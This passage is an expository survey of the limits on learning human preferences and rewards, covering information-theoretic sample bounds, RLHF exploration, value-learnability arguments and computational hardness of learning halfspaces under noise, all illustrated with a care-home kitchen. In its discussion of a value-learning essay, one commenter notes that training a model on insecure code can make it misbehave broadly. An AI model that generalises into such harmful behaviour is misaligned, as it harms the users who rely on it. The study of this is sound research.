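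Suppose the care home counts one meal plan as better than another only if it is at least as good for both enjoyment and nutrition. A survey of enjoyment alone cannot order the plans, because its results would be the same whether nutrition improved or got worse. Adding regular weigh-ins could make it possible to learn the order if weight is a reliable guide to nutrition. Saravanan proves that learning any order defined by linear conditions requires feedback that makes each condition separating better from worse observable, as long as the achievable differences cover every direction. With normally distributed noise, each condition has its own noise level, and the noisiest observable condition determines how hard the order is to learn. If the weigh-ins have four times the variance of the survey, the home needs about four times as many weigh-ins as survey responses to detect a difference of the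 same size.

The test assumes a standard of improvement, so the home must decide that enjoyment and nutrition both count before it can check whether its data are sufficient. But the standard need not be a reward function. If one plan is tastier and the other more nutritious, the home's rule leaves them unranked, whereas a single score would have to place one higher or make them equal. Saravanan proves more generally that feedback can determine the order of policies even when no reward function over states and actions represents that order.

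### Preferences that no score fits

Pooled comparisons may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the residents rank soup above fish above curry, a third rank fish above curry above soup, and the rest rank curry above soup above fish. Two thirds of them then prefer soup to fish, two thirds prefer fish to curry, and two thirds prefer curry to soup.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same cycle to measure how much predictive accuracy is lost by giving each dish a single score. A Bradley-Terry reward function would have to score each dish higher than the next by log 2, the log-odds of a two-thirds majority. These differences would add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, around the cycle, but differences between scores must add up to zero, so no reward function fits. The closest fit gives all three dishes the same score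 and predicts even odds for every pair. It loses 0.057 nats of predictive accuracy per comparison, and more data or a larger model would not recover any of it.

A reward model converts each response into a list of features and scores those features, so responses with the same features must get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess prediction error is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the information lost when responses that people distinguish have the same features. The second is the error from fitting one score to the preferences that remain visible in the features. In the kitchen example, if soup and curry have the same features, the cycle disappears, because "soup or curry" and fish are chosen equally often. The error is still 0.057 nats, but all of it now comes from the lost information.

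Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the first part and tend to increase the second, so an intermediate number of features may be best. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbots, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number. An ideal learner, with unlimited data and perfect fitting, would not have a higher total error with richer features, because it could ignore the extra ones and reproduce the scores of a coarser reward model. The intermediate optimum therefore probably reflects finite data, imperfect training or the paper's restriction on how far apart scores may be.

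The error that a cycle causes is different because it affects every method that assigns one score to each response. With many options, even finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons is NP-hard. A method that works directly from the comparisons doesn't need a ranking. Nash learning, for example, would have the kitchen serve soup, fish and curry equally often, since two thirds of the residents would vote to replace any dish it served every week.

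## How many answers are needed, whatever the computing power

Suppose the kitchen has the right human model and a kind of feedback that would eventually reveal everything it needs. It still has to collect the answers from residents, who have limited patience. The smallest number of answers that could be enough depends on how many possibilities the kitchen must tell apart and how much each answer can reveal, and a faster computer changes neither.

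### Bits per answer

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely, the reply carries less, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Suppose the kitchen has a list of 1,024 value systems, one of them the resident's, and considers them all equally likely. An error-free answer can at best halve the list. Since 1,024 is 2^10, finding the resident's value system takes at least ten questions.

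Now suppose that each answer has a probability p of being the wrong way round. Someone who knew the resident's values perfectly would still be unsure whether she was about to slip. The size of that uncertainty, in bits, is the *entropy*

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If a person answers wrongly with probability p, H(p) bits of that concern her mistakes, where H is the binary entropy function, so at most 1 − H(p) bits concern her values. If she is right 75% of the time, H(p) is 0.811 and at most 0.189 bits remain. Learning ten bits about her values then takes at least 10/0.189, or about 53, questions.

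This calculation assumes that her slips are independent and equally likely on every question. It holds however the kitchen picks its questions, even if each one depends on all the earlier answers. A kitchen that accepts a 5% risk of naming the wrong value system still needs at least 49 answers. A simple method is to ask ten questions that each halve the list, repeat each one 23 times and take the majority answer, but this takes 230 questions for about the same risk. Shannon's theory of noisy communication shows that better-designed questions can come close to the minimum when the list is long. But to answer them, she would have to say whether her value system falls in some arbitrary half of the list, which nobody could do. Questions about dishes usually divide the list less evenly, so each answer gives less information.

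The number of questions grows slowly with the length of the list. Doubling the list adds only about five questions, and a list of a million value systems takes about 106. Unreliable answers increase the number much more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the resident is right only 52.5% of the time when two dishes differ by a tenth of a unit. Each answer then carries at most 0.0018 bits, so even the list of 1,024 takes more than 5,500 questions.

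### From two candidates to many

A reward function is usually a set of numbers rather than an entry on a list, and the kitchen needs only approximate values. Statisticians reduce the problem of estimating them to one of telling candidates apart. The simplest way, already used for soup and fish, is *Le Cam's two-point method*, in which we choose two reward functions that generate similar answers but that no single output would suit. KL divergence measures how much the answers differ. It adds up across independent answers, so asking the same question n times gives n times the divergence of asking it once. If the total is small, every learner must often be wrong about at least one of the two reward functions.

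Chen, Chi and colleagues give a version with explicit numbers. For a total divergence of K, measured with natural logarithms, every learner's probability of error on one of the two candidates is at least the larger of ¼e^(−K) and ½(1 − √(K/2)). If a resident prefers either soup or fish by one unit, each answer contributes 0.462 to K. A 5% risk of error requires K to be at least 1.62, so the kitchen needs at least four answers. The exact number, from the first section, is eleven. For a preference of a tenth of a unit, the method gives a minimum of 325 answers, while the exact number is about 1,080. The method underestimates by a factor of about three in both cases, but it correctly shows how fast the number grows as the preference weakens.

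Two candidates cannot show how the difficulty grows with the number of things to learn. *Fano's inequality* handles many at once. If a learner must name one of M equally likely candidates, and n answers carry at most I bits each, then

P(error) ≥ 1 − (nI + 1) / log₂ M.

If the list has 1,024 value systems and each answer is right 75% of the time, twenty answers carry at most 3.8 bits of information. Any learner that stops after twenty answers will name the wrong value system at least 52% of the time.

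To apply this to the rewards of d dishes, let each dish be worth either δ more or δ less than average, where δ is small. This gives 2^d candidates. We can use results from coding theory to choose a subset whose size still grows exponentially with d, and in which any two candidates disagree about a sizeable fraction of the dishes. Identifying one candidate in this subset takes on the order of d bits. Each comparison provides at most on the order of δ² bits, because the dishes are so close in value. So the kitchen needs on the order of d/δ² comparisons.

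### Rates for comparisons

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a bound of this kind for a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. They assume that:

- answers are independent, and the probability of each depends only on the difference between two rewards, through a known formula with a known level of noise;
- the rewards add up to zero, which fixes the zero point, and lie between −B and B for some known B;
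- the learner fixes the pairs before seeing any answers, and the pairs link all the items, directly or through other items.

Once n is large enough, every learner has an average squared error per item of at least order d/n for some reward function. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate if the learner compares all pairs equally often.

Suppose the kitchen needs to estimate the rewards of forty dishes with a typical error of a tenth of a unit, and that β is 1 and the dishes are close in value. By standard large-sample theory, it would need about 7,600 comparisons, which would take 146 years at one question a week.

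The number of answers needed also depends on which pairs are compared. If the kitchen compares each dish only with the next one on the menu, errors accumulate along the chain, and it needs about fourteen times as many answers for the same average accuracy. The general bounds are less exact for a chain, where the lower bound of Shah and colleagues on the total squared error grows as d³/n and their upper bound as d⁴/n. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that their characterisation is not sharp in general.

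One might expect numerical ratings to be far more efficient, since a number can carry many bits. Shah and colleagues prove that the error falls at the same rate with ratings as with comparisons, apart from a constant factor. Noise explains this. If ratings vary from one occasion to the next about as much as the items themselves differ, a rating carries only about half a bit. Which format is better then depends on how noisily people use each one. (Comparisons that never err are an exception, because they hide the size of a difference.)

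Reward models for language models typically score each response with a weighted sum of features taken from the network. Liu and colleagues list the number of features for several networks, from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. In the worst case, each feature marks a single item, and learning the weights is the same as learning a separate reward for each item. Any guarantee that covers every possible set of features must therefore require more answers as the number of features grows. Useful features overlap between responses, so the typical case may be much easier.

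### Rates for demonstrations

The same arguments apply to inverse reinforcement learning, but there the learner usually cannot choose the questions. Suppose a care home has forty rooms with two armchairs in each, and a resident always takes the chair she prefers. Her choice does not affect which room she visits next, and her taste in one room does not predict her taste in another. There are 2^40 possible reward functions. Her first visit to a room reveals one bit, and later visits reveal nothing more. If she picks a room at random each day, an observer has to wait 171 days on average to see her in all forty. With n rooms, the wait grows as n log n.

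If she chooses noisily, an observer must see her visit each room many times. Suppose she values one chair in a room a tenth of a unit more than the other, and β is 1. By Le Cam's method, the observer needs to see at least 325 visits to that room to identify the chair she prefers with a 5% risk of error. If she goes there once every hundred days, that takes around 32,500 days. Watching her in other rooms doesn't help unless the observer assumes that her tastes across rooms are related. An experimenter who could choose the rooms would avoid the wait, but would still need at least 325 observations in that room.

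A learner that knows exactly what someone wants must still observe where actions lead before it can evaluate a long plan in an unfamiliar world. Chen, Chi and colleagues consider a learner that knows the policy and the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and only has to estimate the policy's value from each state. To come within ε in every state, it needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) observed transitions per state, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method does better in the worst case. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the effective horizon from ten steps to a hundred and multiplies this number by a thousand.

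### When the range of rewards is large

Shah and colleagues need their limit B on the size of the rewards because without it the worst-case error is infinite. If the resident chooses soup over gruel every time, soup may be worth 10 units more to her or 1,000.

Large differences also make it hard to compare two good options by way of a bad one. Suppose soup and fish are worth 10 and 11 units more than gruel, but the kitchen doesn't know which is which and only offers gruel against one of them at a time. The resident picks gruel about 45 times in a million against the worse dish and 17 times in a million against the better one. By Le Cam's method, a kitchen that tests both dishes against gruel equally often needs more than 110,000 answers to identify the better one with a 5% risk of error. If it offered soup against fish instead, it would need eleven. Each additional unit between gruel and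 the other two dishes multiplies the 110,000 by about 2.7 but leaves the eleven unchanged.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) study online RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons as the model trains. In every earlier guarantee for online RLHF, the number of comparisons needed grew exponentially with the range of rewards, and Xie and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that this might be unavoidable. Chen and colleagues trace the growth to the flatness of the Bradley-Terry curve when rewards are far apart. Where two rewards differ by R, the curve's slope is about e^(−R), so a small error in an estimated probability can mean an error about e^R times larger in the reward.

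Chen, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids this exponential loss by raising the standard of comparison in stages. The first stage compares new responses with those of the original model, and each later stage compares them with those of the improved model from the stage before. While this baseline is far below the best possible response, a response that beats it almost as reliably as the best one would must be better than the baseline by at least a constant amount. About R stages are therefore enough to bring the baseline close to the best. Once new responses are better than the baseline by no more than one unit of reward, differences in reward can be inferred from differences in win probability with a loss of order R instead of e^R.

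Ignoring logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the algorithm needs on the order of dR⁷ log N/ε² comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and ε is the permitted loss of reward. The theorem assumes:

- Bradley-Terry answers and a known range R;
- a true reward function that is among the candidates;
- preference probabilities that are weighted sums of d known features of each pair of responses;
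- a best policy that is not too far from the original model.

This bound is on the number of answers, not the computing time needed to find the best-fitting policy at each step. Its R⁷ factor is also large. For R = 10, R⁷ is ten million and e^R is about 22,000, so with equal constants the exponential would be smaller until R passed 21. Both bounds are guarantees, not estimates of how many answers an algorithm will need in practice.

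In the experiments, a reward model replaced human labellers, and the gains were modest. On new prompts of the same kind as in training, the staged algorithm had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two existing methods. A separate test supports the explanation more directly. When a simpler algorithm compared its new responses only with the original model's, the distribution of its rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds, but the distribution kept shifting when the algorithm compared its current responses with each other.

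Chen, Chi and colleagues describe a similar method by Li and Yan (2025) that draws one response from the current model and one from its predecessor. For a finite set of options, the method avoids the exponential factor but may learn more slowly as data accumulate. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the factor by measuring regret in win probabilities instead of rewards.

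With better questions, finding the best option no longer takes exponentially many answers, but measuring a large difference in value also requires an option in between. If the menu contains only gruel and soup, estimating a gap of 10 units to within one unit takes on the order of e^10 answers. The kitchen can choose between the two without that estimate, but would need it to decide whether a small chance of soup makes up for probably getting gruel. It could instead ask the resident about that gamble directly. If the resident weighs outcomes by their probability, a one-in-ten chance of soup, with gruel otherwise, is worth one unit more than certain gruel, and comparisons measure a gap of that size well.

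### When anything could be valuable

Every bound so far starts from a restricted candidate set, such as a list of 1,024 value systems or the rewards of d dishes. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask which candidate sets make learning possible. In their setting, a language model generates k responses to a prompt and the learner must pick a good one. The learner trains on m prompts, each with k correctly labeled responses. The true reward function, which labels each response good or bad, belongs to the candidate set, and the language model produces a good response to each prompt with at least some fixed probability. A candidate set is learnable if, for any desired accuracy, some finite k and m are enough whichever candidate is true and however the prompts are distributed.

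The number of answers needed depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the *alignment dimension*. Take d pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt. Suppose that for every way of marking one response in each pair as good and the other as bad, the candidate set contains a reward function that agrees with the marks. Then learning about some of the pairs tells the learner nothing about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such pairs exist. They prove that a candidate set is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

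The impossibility proof uses a coin toss for each pair to decide which response is good. The language model picks a pair uniformly at random, then picks uniformly between its two responses. The training data contain mk responses, so they reveal at most mk coin tosses. If d is at least 4mk², there is at least a 75% chance that all k responses to a new prompt come from pairs the learner has never seen. In that case, whichever response it picks is bad with probability 1/2. Its average error is therefore at least 3/8, and since this is an average over the coin tosses, the average error must be at least 3/8 for some particular reward function. If the dimension is infinite, a large enough d exists for every finite amount of data, so every learner fails. Computing power is irrelevant because the tosses are independent and the data therefore contain no information about the unseen ones.

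If there are infinitely many prompts with at least two responses each, a candidate set that includes every possible reward function has an infinite alignment dimension. A learner that assumes nothing about what people value therefore cannot learn to choose well for them from a finite number of labels. With finitely many prompts, learning is possible in principle but amounts to memorising. Suppose there are a million equally common prompts, each with one good response and one bad one. A learner with no further assumptions has to see labels for three quarters of the prompts before its error rate falls to one in eight.

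These results show that a learner needs assumptions that connect its cases. They do not show that human values are unlearnable, since those values may well have the necessary structure. Assuming flawless labels makes the impossibility result stronger, because a learner could add random errors to correct labels itself, so noise of that kind cannot help. Noise can reveal strength of preference in other settings, but strength of preference does not exist when rewards are binary. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the problem of learning real-valued rewards from comparisons.

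If the dimension d is finite, a learner can learn from a number of prompts that grows roughly as k²d/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. The learner trains a predictor of which response in a pair is good, uses it to compare all k new responses with each other, and picks the one with the most wins.

Values can be complicated and still have a small alignment dimension. Suppose the resident always accepts tea but accepts coffee only on certain days, which follow no pattern. Nobody could predict those days from a finite record. But the setting guarantees with high probability that at least one available option is acceptable, so the kitchen can serve tea whenever it is available and coffee when it is the only option. The alignment dimension is zero, and the kitchen needs no data.

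In another of their examples, responses have a fixed order and every response up to an unknown cutoff is good, like curries ordered by spiciness for guests with different tolerances. Serving the mildest curry available always works. A learner that first labels every curry acceptable or unacceptable, then picks one it labelled acceptable, can fail because it has to guess each new guest's cutoff. A numerical score that favours milder curries would avoid the problem. The outcome in both examples depends on whether the candidate value systems agree on a safe choice, which they can do while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

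### Are values learnable only if they are low-dimensional?

The online essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that people's values are learnable only because they depend on a few underlying quantities. On this view, evolution channelled human motivation through a few narrow bottlenecks in the brain so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. The author is confident about the direction of the argument but not about its numbers.

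The numbers come from a formula by Abbeel and Ng, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. A learner can do nearly as well as a demonstrator, by her own standards, after seeing

m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k/δ)

independent demonstrations, where ε is the permitted loss of total reward and δ the risk of failure. With k = 1,000, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 20 billion. With k = 10, it comes to about 120 million. The essay concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless, while learning simple ones might be feasible.

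This conclusion treats a sufficient number of demonstrations as a necessary one. The formula guarantees that 20 billion demonstrations are enough, but does not rule out that a thousand would be. Most of the figure's size comes from the terms for accuracy and horizon, which contribute a factor of a million, rather than from the complexity of values. The essay describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but with γ = 0.99 the total reward can reach 100, so the permitted loss is a thousandth of the maximum. Allowing a loss of a tenth of the maximum would reduce the figure to about two million demonstrations with a thousand features. Learning from comparisons can require fewer answers still. By the same calculation as for the forty dishes, learning the rewards of a thousand items to within a tenth of a unit takes about 200,000 comparisons. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable,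 but they show that a thousand dimensions do not necessarily make learning infeasible.

The essay quotes two studies of language models as evidence that values are low-dimensional. One split a reward model's features into 2,048 directions, ordered by how much the data varied along each. Most of the directions in the first hundred that predicted preferences well came before the fortieth. The other found that four directions reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. A commenter adds that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other ways, and that one or a few directions inside the model often control the change.

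Another commenter replies that such a direction does not contain a description of goodness. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but sending only that direction to someone who had never heard of elephants would tell them nothing. The direction works because the rest of the model already represents the concept. The same commenter questions the argument from evolution, because even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple, what a person comes to value also depends on a lifetime of complicated experience. The evidence from preference training is also limited, because it shows how much one set of training data changed a model, and those data may cover only a small part of what people care about.

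The essay proposes a test of whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. That result would be informative about the questions in the test, but it wouldn't show how the person's values apply to situations unlike those in the questions.

Values can also be learnable without being low-dimensional. Each of the 1,024 value systems on the kitchen's list could take thousands of numbers to describe, and finding the right one would still require only ten bits. The number of answers needed depends on how many possibilities remain once the learner has used everything it already knows. One of the commenters estimates that a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters must represent its concept of goodness in less than eight gigabytes, which is 64 billion bits. No one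 could supply that much information through comparisons, but the model gets it from text, and comparisons then only have to select among concepts it already has. If the right concept is not among them, more comparisons will lead the learner to the one that best predicts the answers, as happens with a misspecified human model.

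## Computational hardness and the kind of mistakes people make

The bounds on the number of answers assume that a learner can test every candidate reward function against the data. An ordinary computer in a kitchen has to find a good candidate without testing them all. Whether it can depends less on how many mistakes the resident makes than on how those mistakes are spread over the questions.

### Preferences as halfspaces

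Suppose the kitchen describes every dish by d numbers, such as its saltiness, warmth and softness, and the resident gives these features weights w. A dish with features x is worth w·x to her, the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. She prefers dish x to dish y when w·(x − y) is positive. Each question then corresponds to a point, x − y, and the points for which she prefers x lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, a region called a *halfspace*. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this correspondence to study preferences with results about learning halfspaces, one of the oldest problems in machine learning.

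If the resident never errs, the problem is easy. Each answer gives an inequality that her weights must satisfy, and linear programming quickly finds weights that satisfy them all. Ge and colleagues point out that on the order of d/ε answers are then enough to predict all but a fraction ε of her later choices.

Once she makes mistakes, there may be no weights that fit every answer. Let *opt* be the fraction of her answers that the best possible weights would predict wrongly. A learner with unlimited time can choose the weights that mispredict the fewest of the answers it has seen. As in the earlier problem of items with unknown weights, order d/ε² answers are enough for its error rate to be within ε of opt, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. So a polynomial number of answers is enough for every kind of mistake below, but whether a fast algorithm can learn from those answers depends on the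 kind of mistake.

### Slips that follow a known formula

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fast algorithm can estimate how much weight the resident gives each feature of a dish. For each answer, let z be the features of the dish she picked minus those of the dish she rejected. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights w that minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−w·z)) over all her answers. This function is *convex*, or shaped like a bowl, so a computer can start anywhere and reach the lowest point by moving downhill. Ge and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhu and colleagues showing that this fit recovers the weights efficiently if the questions vary enough in every direction.

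Ge and colleagues also prove a negative result that covers Bradley-Terry noise, but the obstacle there is near-ties, not computation. If every question is a near-tie and the learner must name the dish the resident really prefers, the number of answers needed can grow exponentially with 1/ε. A kitchen that only has to predict her answers does not need so many, because her answers to near-ties are almost random and even the best weights cannot predict them well.

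The function stays convex whatever the resident answers, but its lowest point is a good guide to her preferences only if her mistakes roughly follow the formula. Suppose spiciness is the only feature. In 90% of the questions, the two curries differ by one step on the spice scale, and she picks the milder one. In the other 10%, they differ by ten steps, and she picks the hotter one to impress her neighbour. A negative weight on spice predicts her answers best and is wrong 10% of the time. But the Bradley-Terry fit gives spice a slightly positive weight, which is wrong 90% of the time, because a ten-step question affects the fitted weight ten times as much as a one-step question.

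With one feature, the kitchen could avoid this error by trying both signs and counting mistakes. But forty features have about a trillion combinations of signs, even ignoring the sizes of the weights, so the kitchen needs a faster method that still works when she makes mistakes.

### Slips that are equally likely on every question

Suppose instead that each answer has the same probability η, less than one half, of being reversed. Every average's distance from 50% is then multiplied by 1 − 2η. If the resident would pick the warmer dish 70% of the time without slips, and η is 10%, she picks it 66% of the time. Her lead over 50% falls from 20 points to 16, and dividing by 1 − 2η, here 0.8, recovers the original 20.

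Kearns proved that *statistical query* algorithms, which use only approximate averages, can make this correction. In 1998, Blum and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces with uniform flips. Nasser and Tiegel (2022) note in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that its error comes arbitrarily close to η, the lowest possible.

### Slips that are likelier on some questions

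People are more likely to slip on some questions than on others. In the *Massart noise* model, the probability of a slip can depend on the question in any way but never exceeds a limit η below one half. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) mentions human annotation as one source of such errors. The resident now makes no more mistakes than she would with uniform flips. Nasser and Tiegel report that a learner with unlimited time needs on the order of d log(1/ε)/((1 − 2η)²ε) answers to come within ε of opt. But the correction for uniform flips no longer works, because the shrinkage differs from question to question and the kitchen doesn't know by how much.

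Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) report in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that for decades, nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee an error of 49% or less, even when no answer had more than a 1% chance of being wrong. In 2019, researchers found a fast algorithm that guarantees an error of at most η + ε, where η is the maximum chance that any answer is wrong and ε is a small margin. That guarantee is close to the best possible if the resident errs at a rate near η on most questions. If she errs on only a few, the lowest achievable error, opt, can be far below η, and the guarantee is weak.

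Diakonikolas and Kane prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant multiple of η, and Nasser and Tiegel raise this bound to η itself. Here, an efficient algorithm is one that requests polynomially many averages, none of them more than polynomially precise. To see how weak a guarantee of η can be, suppose the kitchen always offers a new dish against porridge, η is 20%, and the resident picks the new dish 80% of the time. A kitchen that ignores the features and always predicts the new dish is wrong 20% of the time. In the cases that Nasser and Tiegel construct, the best weights are almost never wrong and the great majority of questions have no noise at all. Yet an efficient statistical query algorithm cannot reliably beat the kitchen that ignores the features. (Comparing everything with porridge lets the differences x − y take any values, so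 results about arbitrary points apply to comparisons too.)

The construction starts with a few basic features and gives the resident weights on their products, such as saltiness times warmth times softness. Along one special direction among the basic features, the questions that get one answer concentrate in different places from those that get the other, but both groups match a bell curve in mean, variance and many higher moments. In every other direction, the questions follow a bell curve exactly. The learner therefore gets almost no information from an average unless it has already guessed the special direction, and there are exponentially many directions to try.

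Diakonikolas and colleagues extend the hardness to all polynomial-time algorithms by assuming that *learning with errors*, a problem from cryptography, takes nearly exponential time to solve. An attacker sees a list of random vectors, each with a number attached, and has to work out whether the numbers are also random or were computed using a secret vector. In the second case, someone multiplied each vector by the same secret vector, added a little noise and kept only the remainder after division by a fixed number. The researchers convert such lists into questions and answers so that some set of weights predicts nearly all the answers if there is a secret, while the answers are almost unrelated to the questions if there isn't. A fast learner with error well below η would therefore solve the attacker's problem. The bound is again a constant multiple of η, and it applies even to learners that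 output a prediction rule other than a set of weights.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of questions. It would be very unusual for a resident's tastes to depend on so many products of features and for the questions to make those tastes so hard to detect. Diakonikolas and Kane cite fast algorithms that come within ε of opt under Massart noise when the questions have a well-behaved distribution and the boundary passes through the origin, as it does for comparisons.

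The kitchen can also avoid this difficulty by repeating its questions. With η at 20%, the majority of 21 independent answers is wrong about one time in a thousand. A few more repetitions make it unlikely that any majority answer in the sample is wrong, and linear programming can then find the weights. Ge and colleagues likewise prove that a learner that chooses its own questions can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise. A learner that can't choose its questions sometimes can't recover the weights even from error-free answers.

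### Mistakes with any pattern

Repeating a question doesn't help if the resident makes the same mistake each time. For example, she might always pick the dish named first, or always misjudge how salty soups are. The *agnostic* model covers all such mistakes by allowing a fraction opt of the answers to be wrong in any pattern.

In 2006, Feldman and colleagues and Guruswami and Raghavendra each proved that finding good weights in this model is NP-hard. Even if some weights predict 99% of the answers, finding weights that predict 51% of them is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. But the kitchen doesn't need weights. Any fast rule that predicted the resident's answers would do, and these results don't rule out finding one of another kind.

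Daniely closed this loophole in 2016 by assuming that certain random logical formulas are hard to analyse. Tiegel's *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) closed it with an assumption that cryptographers have studied more. One of the problems it uses is estimating, to within a polynomial factor, the length of the shortest vector in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. If this is hard for some lattices, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/p(d) for any polynomial p, even when opt tends to zero as d grows.

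In the hard cases for both kinds of mistake, the best weights are almost never wrong. A fast algorithm can still guarantee an error of about 20% when people slip at random, with a probability that varies by question but never exceeds 20%, but it can guarantee little better than a coin toss when mistakes are arbitrary. Both problems become easy if mistakes are rare enough. Nasser and Tiegel explain that when opt, the error rate of the best weights, is at most on the order of (log d)/d, a fast algorithm can find a large enough batch of answers with no mistakes and fit weights to those.

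Arbitrary mistakes are also less damaging when x − y follows a normal distribution. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, study this case for boundaries through the origin. In this setting, fast algorithms can keep the error below a constant multiple of opt. If the constant were 3, for example, and the best weights were wrong 1% of the time, the algorithm would be wrong less than 3% of the time. The standard Bradley-Terry fit does not have this guarantee, because it minimises a convex loss of the usual kind. Huang and Juba cite a proof that no method that minimises such a loss can achieve a constant multiple, even when x − y is normally distributed.

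Getting within a small ε of opt is still hard in this setting. Tiegel reports an algorithm that takes time d^O(1/ε²), and proves under the same lattice assumption that the exponent must grow almost as fast as 1/ε², which is 100 when ε = 0.1. Assuming that learning with errors is hard, Huang and Juba prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee opt plus 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c), for any positive c. This excess falls so slowly that it is still about 0.27 with a million features and c close to zero, so the theorem has little bearing on problems of realistic size.

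### Ranking in the worst case and the typical case

A similar contrast appears when the kitchen needs a ranking instead of weights. Suppose every resident ranks all forty dishes, and the kitchen has to choose one ranking for the whole home. The *Kemeny ranking* has the fewest total disagreements, counting one each time a resident ranks a pair of dishes the other way round. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding it is NP-hard.

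Now suppose there is one true order, and the kitchen sees one answer for each pair of dishes. Each answer is independently right with a fixed probability above one half. The kitchen again looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. Braverman and Mossel showed in 2008 that a polynomial-time algorithm finds it with high probability. Random errors rarely move a dish far, and the number of comparisons a dish wins indicates roughly where it belongs, so the algorithm needs to consider only short-distance rearrangements. With n dishes, the resulting order typically puts every dish within O(log n) places of its true position.

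The two problems have the same objective but differ in where the contradictions come from. Residents who really disagree can produce any pattern of majorities, including patterns that encode computationally hard problems. Independent errors around a single order almost never produce these hard patterns. Even in the hard case, the kitchen can quickly fall back on the ranking of the resident who disagrees least with everyone else. The number of pairs of options on which two residents disagree is at most the sum of the numbers on which each disagrees with the Kemeny ranking. Averaging this bound over all pairs of residents shows that the fallback has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements.

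Economists encounter NP-hardness when they explain inconsistent choices without assuming noise. Suppose the resident picks fish when the menu offers fish and soup, but soup when the menu also offers curry. No single preference order produces both choices, but two orders can if she uses a different one for each menu. Apesteguia and Ballester proved in 2010 that finding the smallest number of orders that explains a person's choices is NP-hard in general.

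If every menu has two dishes, the problem is trivial, because any order and its reverse together explain every possible choice. With larger menus and forty dishes in total, forty orders can explain anything, since the kitchen can put each dish at the top of one order. An explanation is therefore informative only if it uses few orders, and the hard part is making sure it uses as few as possible. A kitchen that only wanted a reasonably simple explanation would not need the exact minimum.

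### What counts as evidence of hardness

Theorists have five main kinds of evidence that no fast algorithm can solve a task:

| Evidence | What the theorem establishes | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hardness | A fast algorithm for the task would quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check | P ≠ NP |
| Planted clique | A fast algorithm for the task would find groups hidden in random networks | Finding such groups is hard |
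| Lattice assumptions | A fast algorithm for the task would solve certain problems on every lattice | Some lattices are hard |
| Statistical queries | No algorithm that uses a feasible number of approximate averages can do the task | Other fast algorithms fail too |
| Low-degree polynomials | No polynomial of low degree in the data can do the task | Other fast algorithms fail too |

The first three kinds give results that apply to all fast algorithms if a conjecture holds. The last two need no conjecture but cover only a restricted class of algorithms.

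In *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, Schramm and Wein (2020) consider it unlikely that problems about random data can be proved hard from P ≠ NP, the assumption that theorists trust most.

The planted clique conjecture concerns the earlier example of a fully connected group hidden in a random network. Suppose the network has n points, each pair is connected with probability one half, and the hidden group has k points. Wein explains that exhaustive search can find the group once k is a little larger than 2 log₂ n, whereas all known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be on the order of √n. For a million points, these thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better than the known ones. Assuming it is true, researchers have proved that many other statistical problems, mostly ones with a similar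 structure, are also hard.

Learning with errors uses random data, but a fast algorithm for it would also solve related lattice problems in the worst case. The random version is therefore hard if those lattice problems are hard on at least some lattices. Tiegel's theorem relies on this assumption, so the theorem is unusually strong evidence that a problem about learning from noisy answers is hard, although the assumption is still stronger than P ≠ NP.

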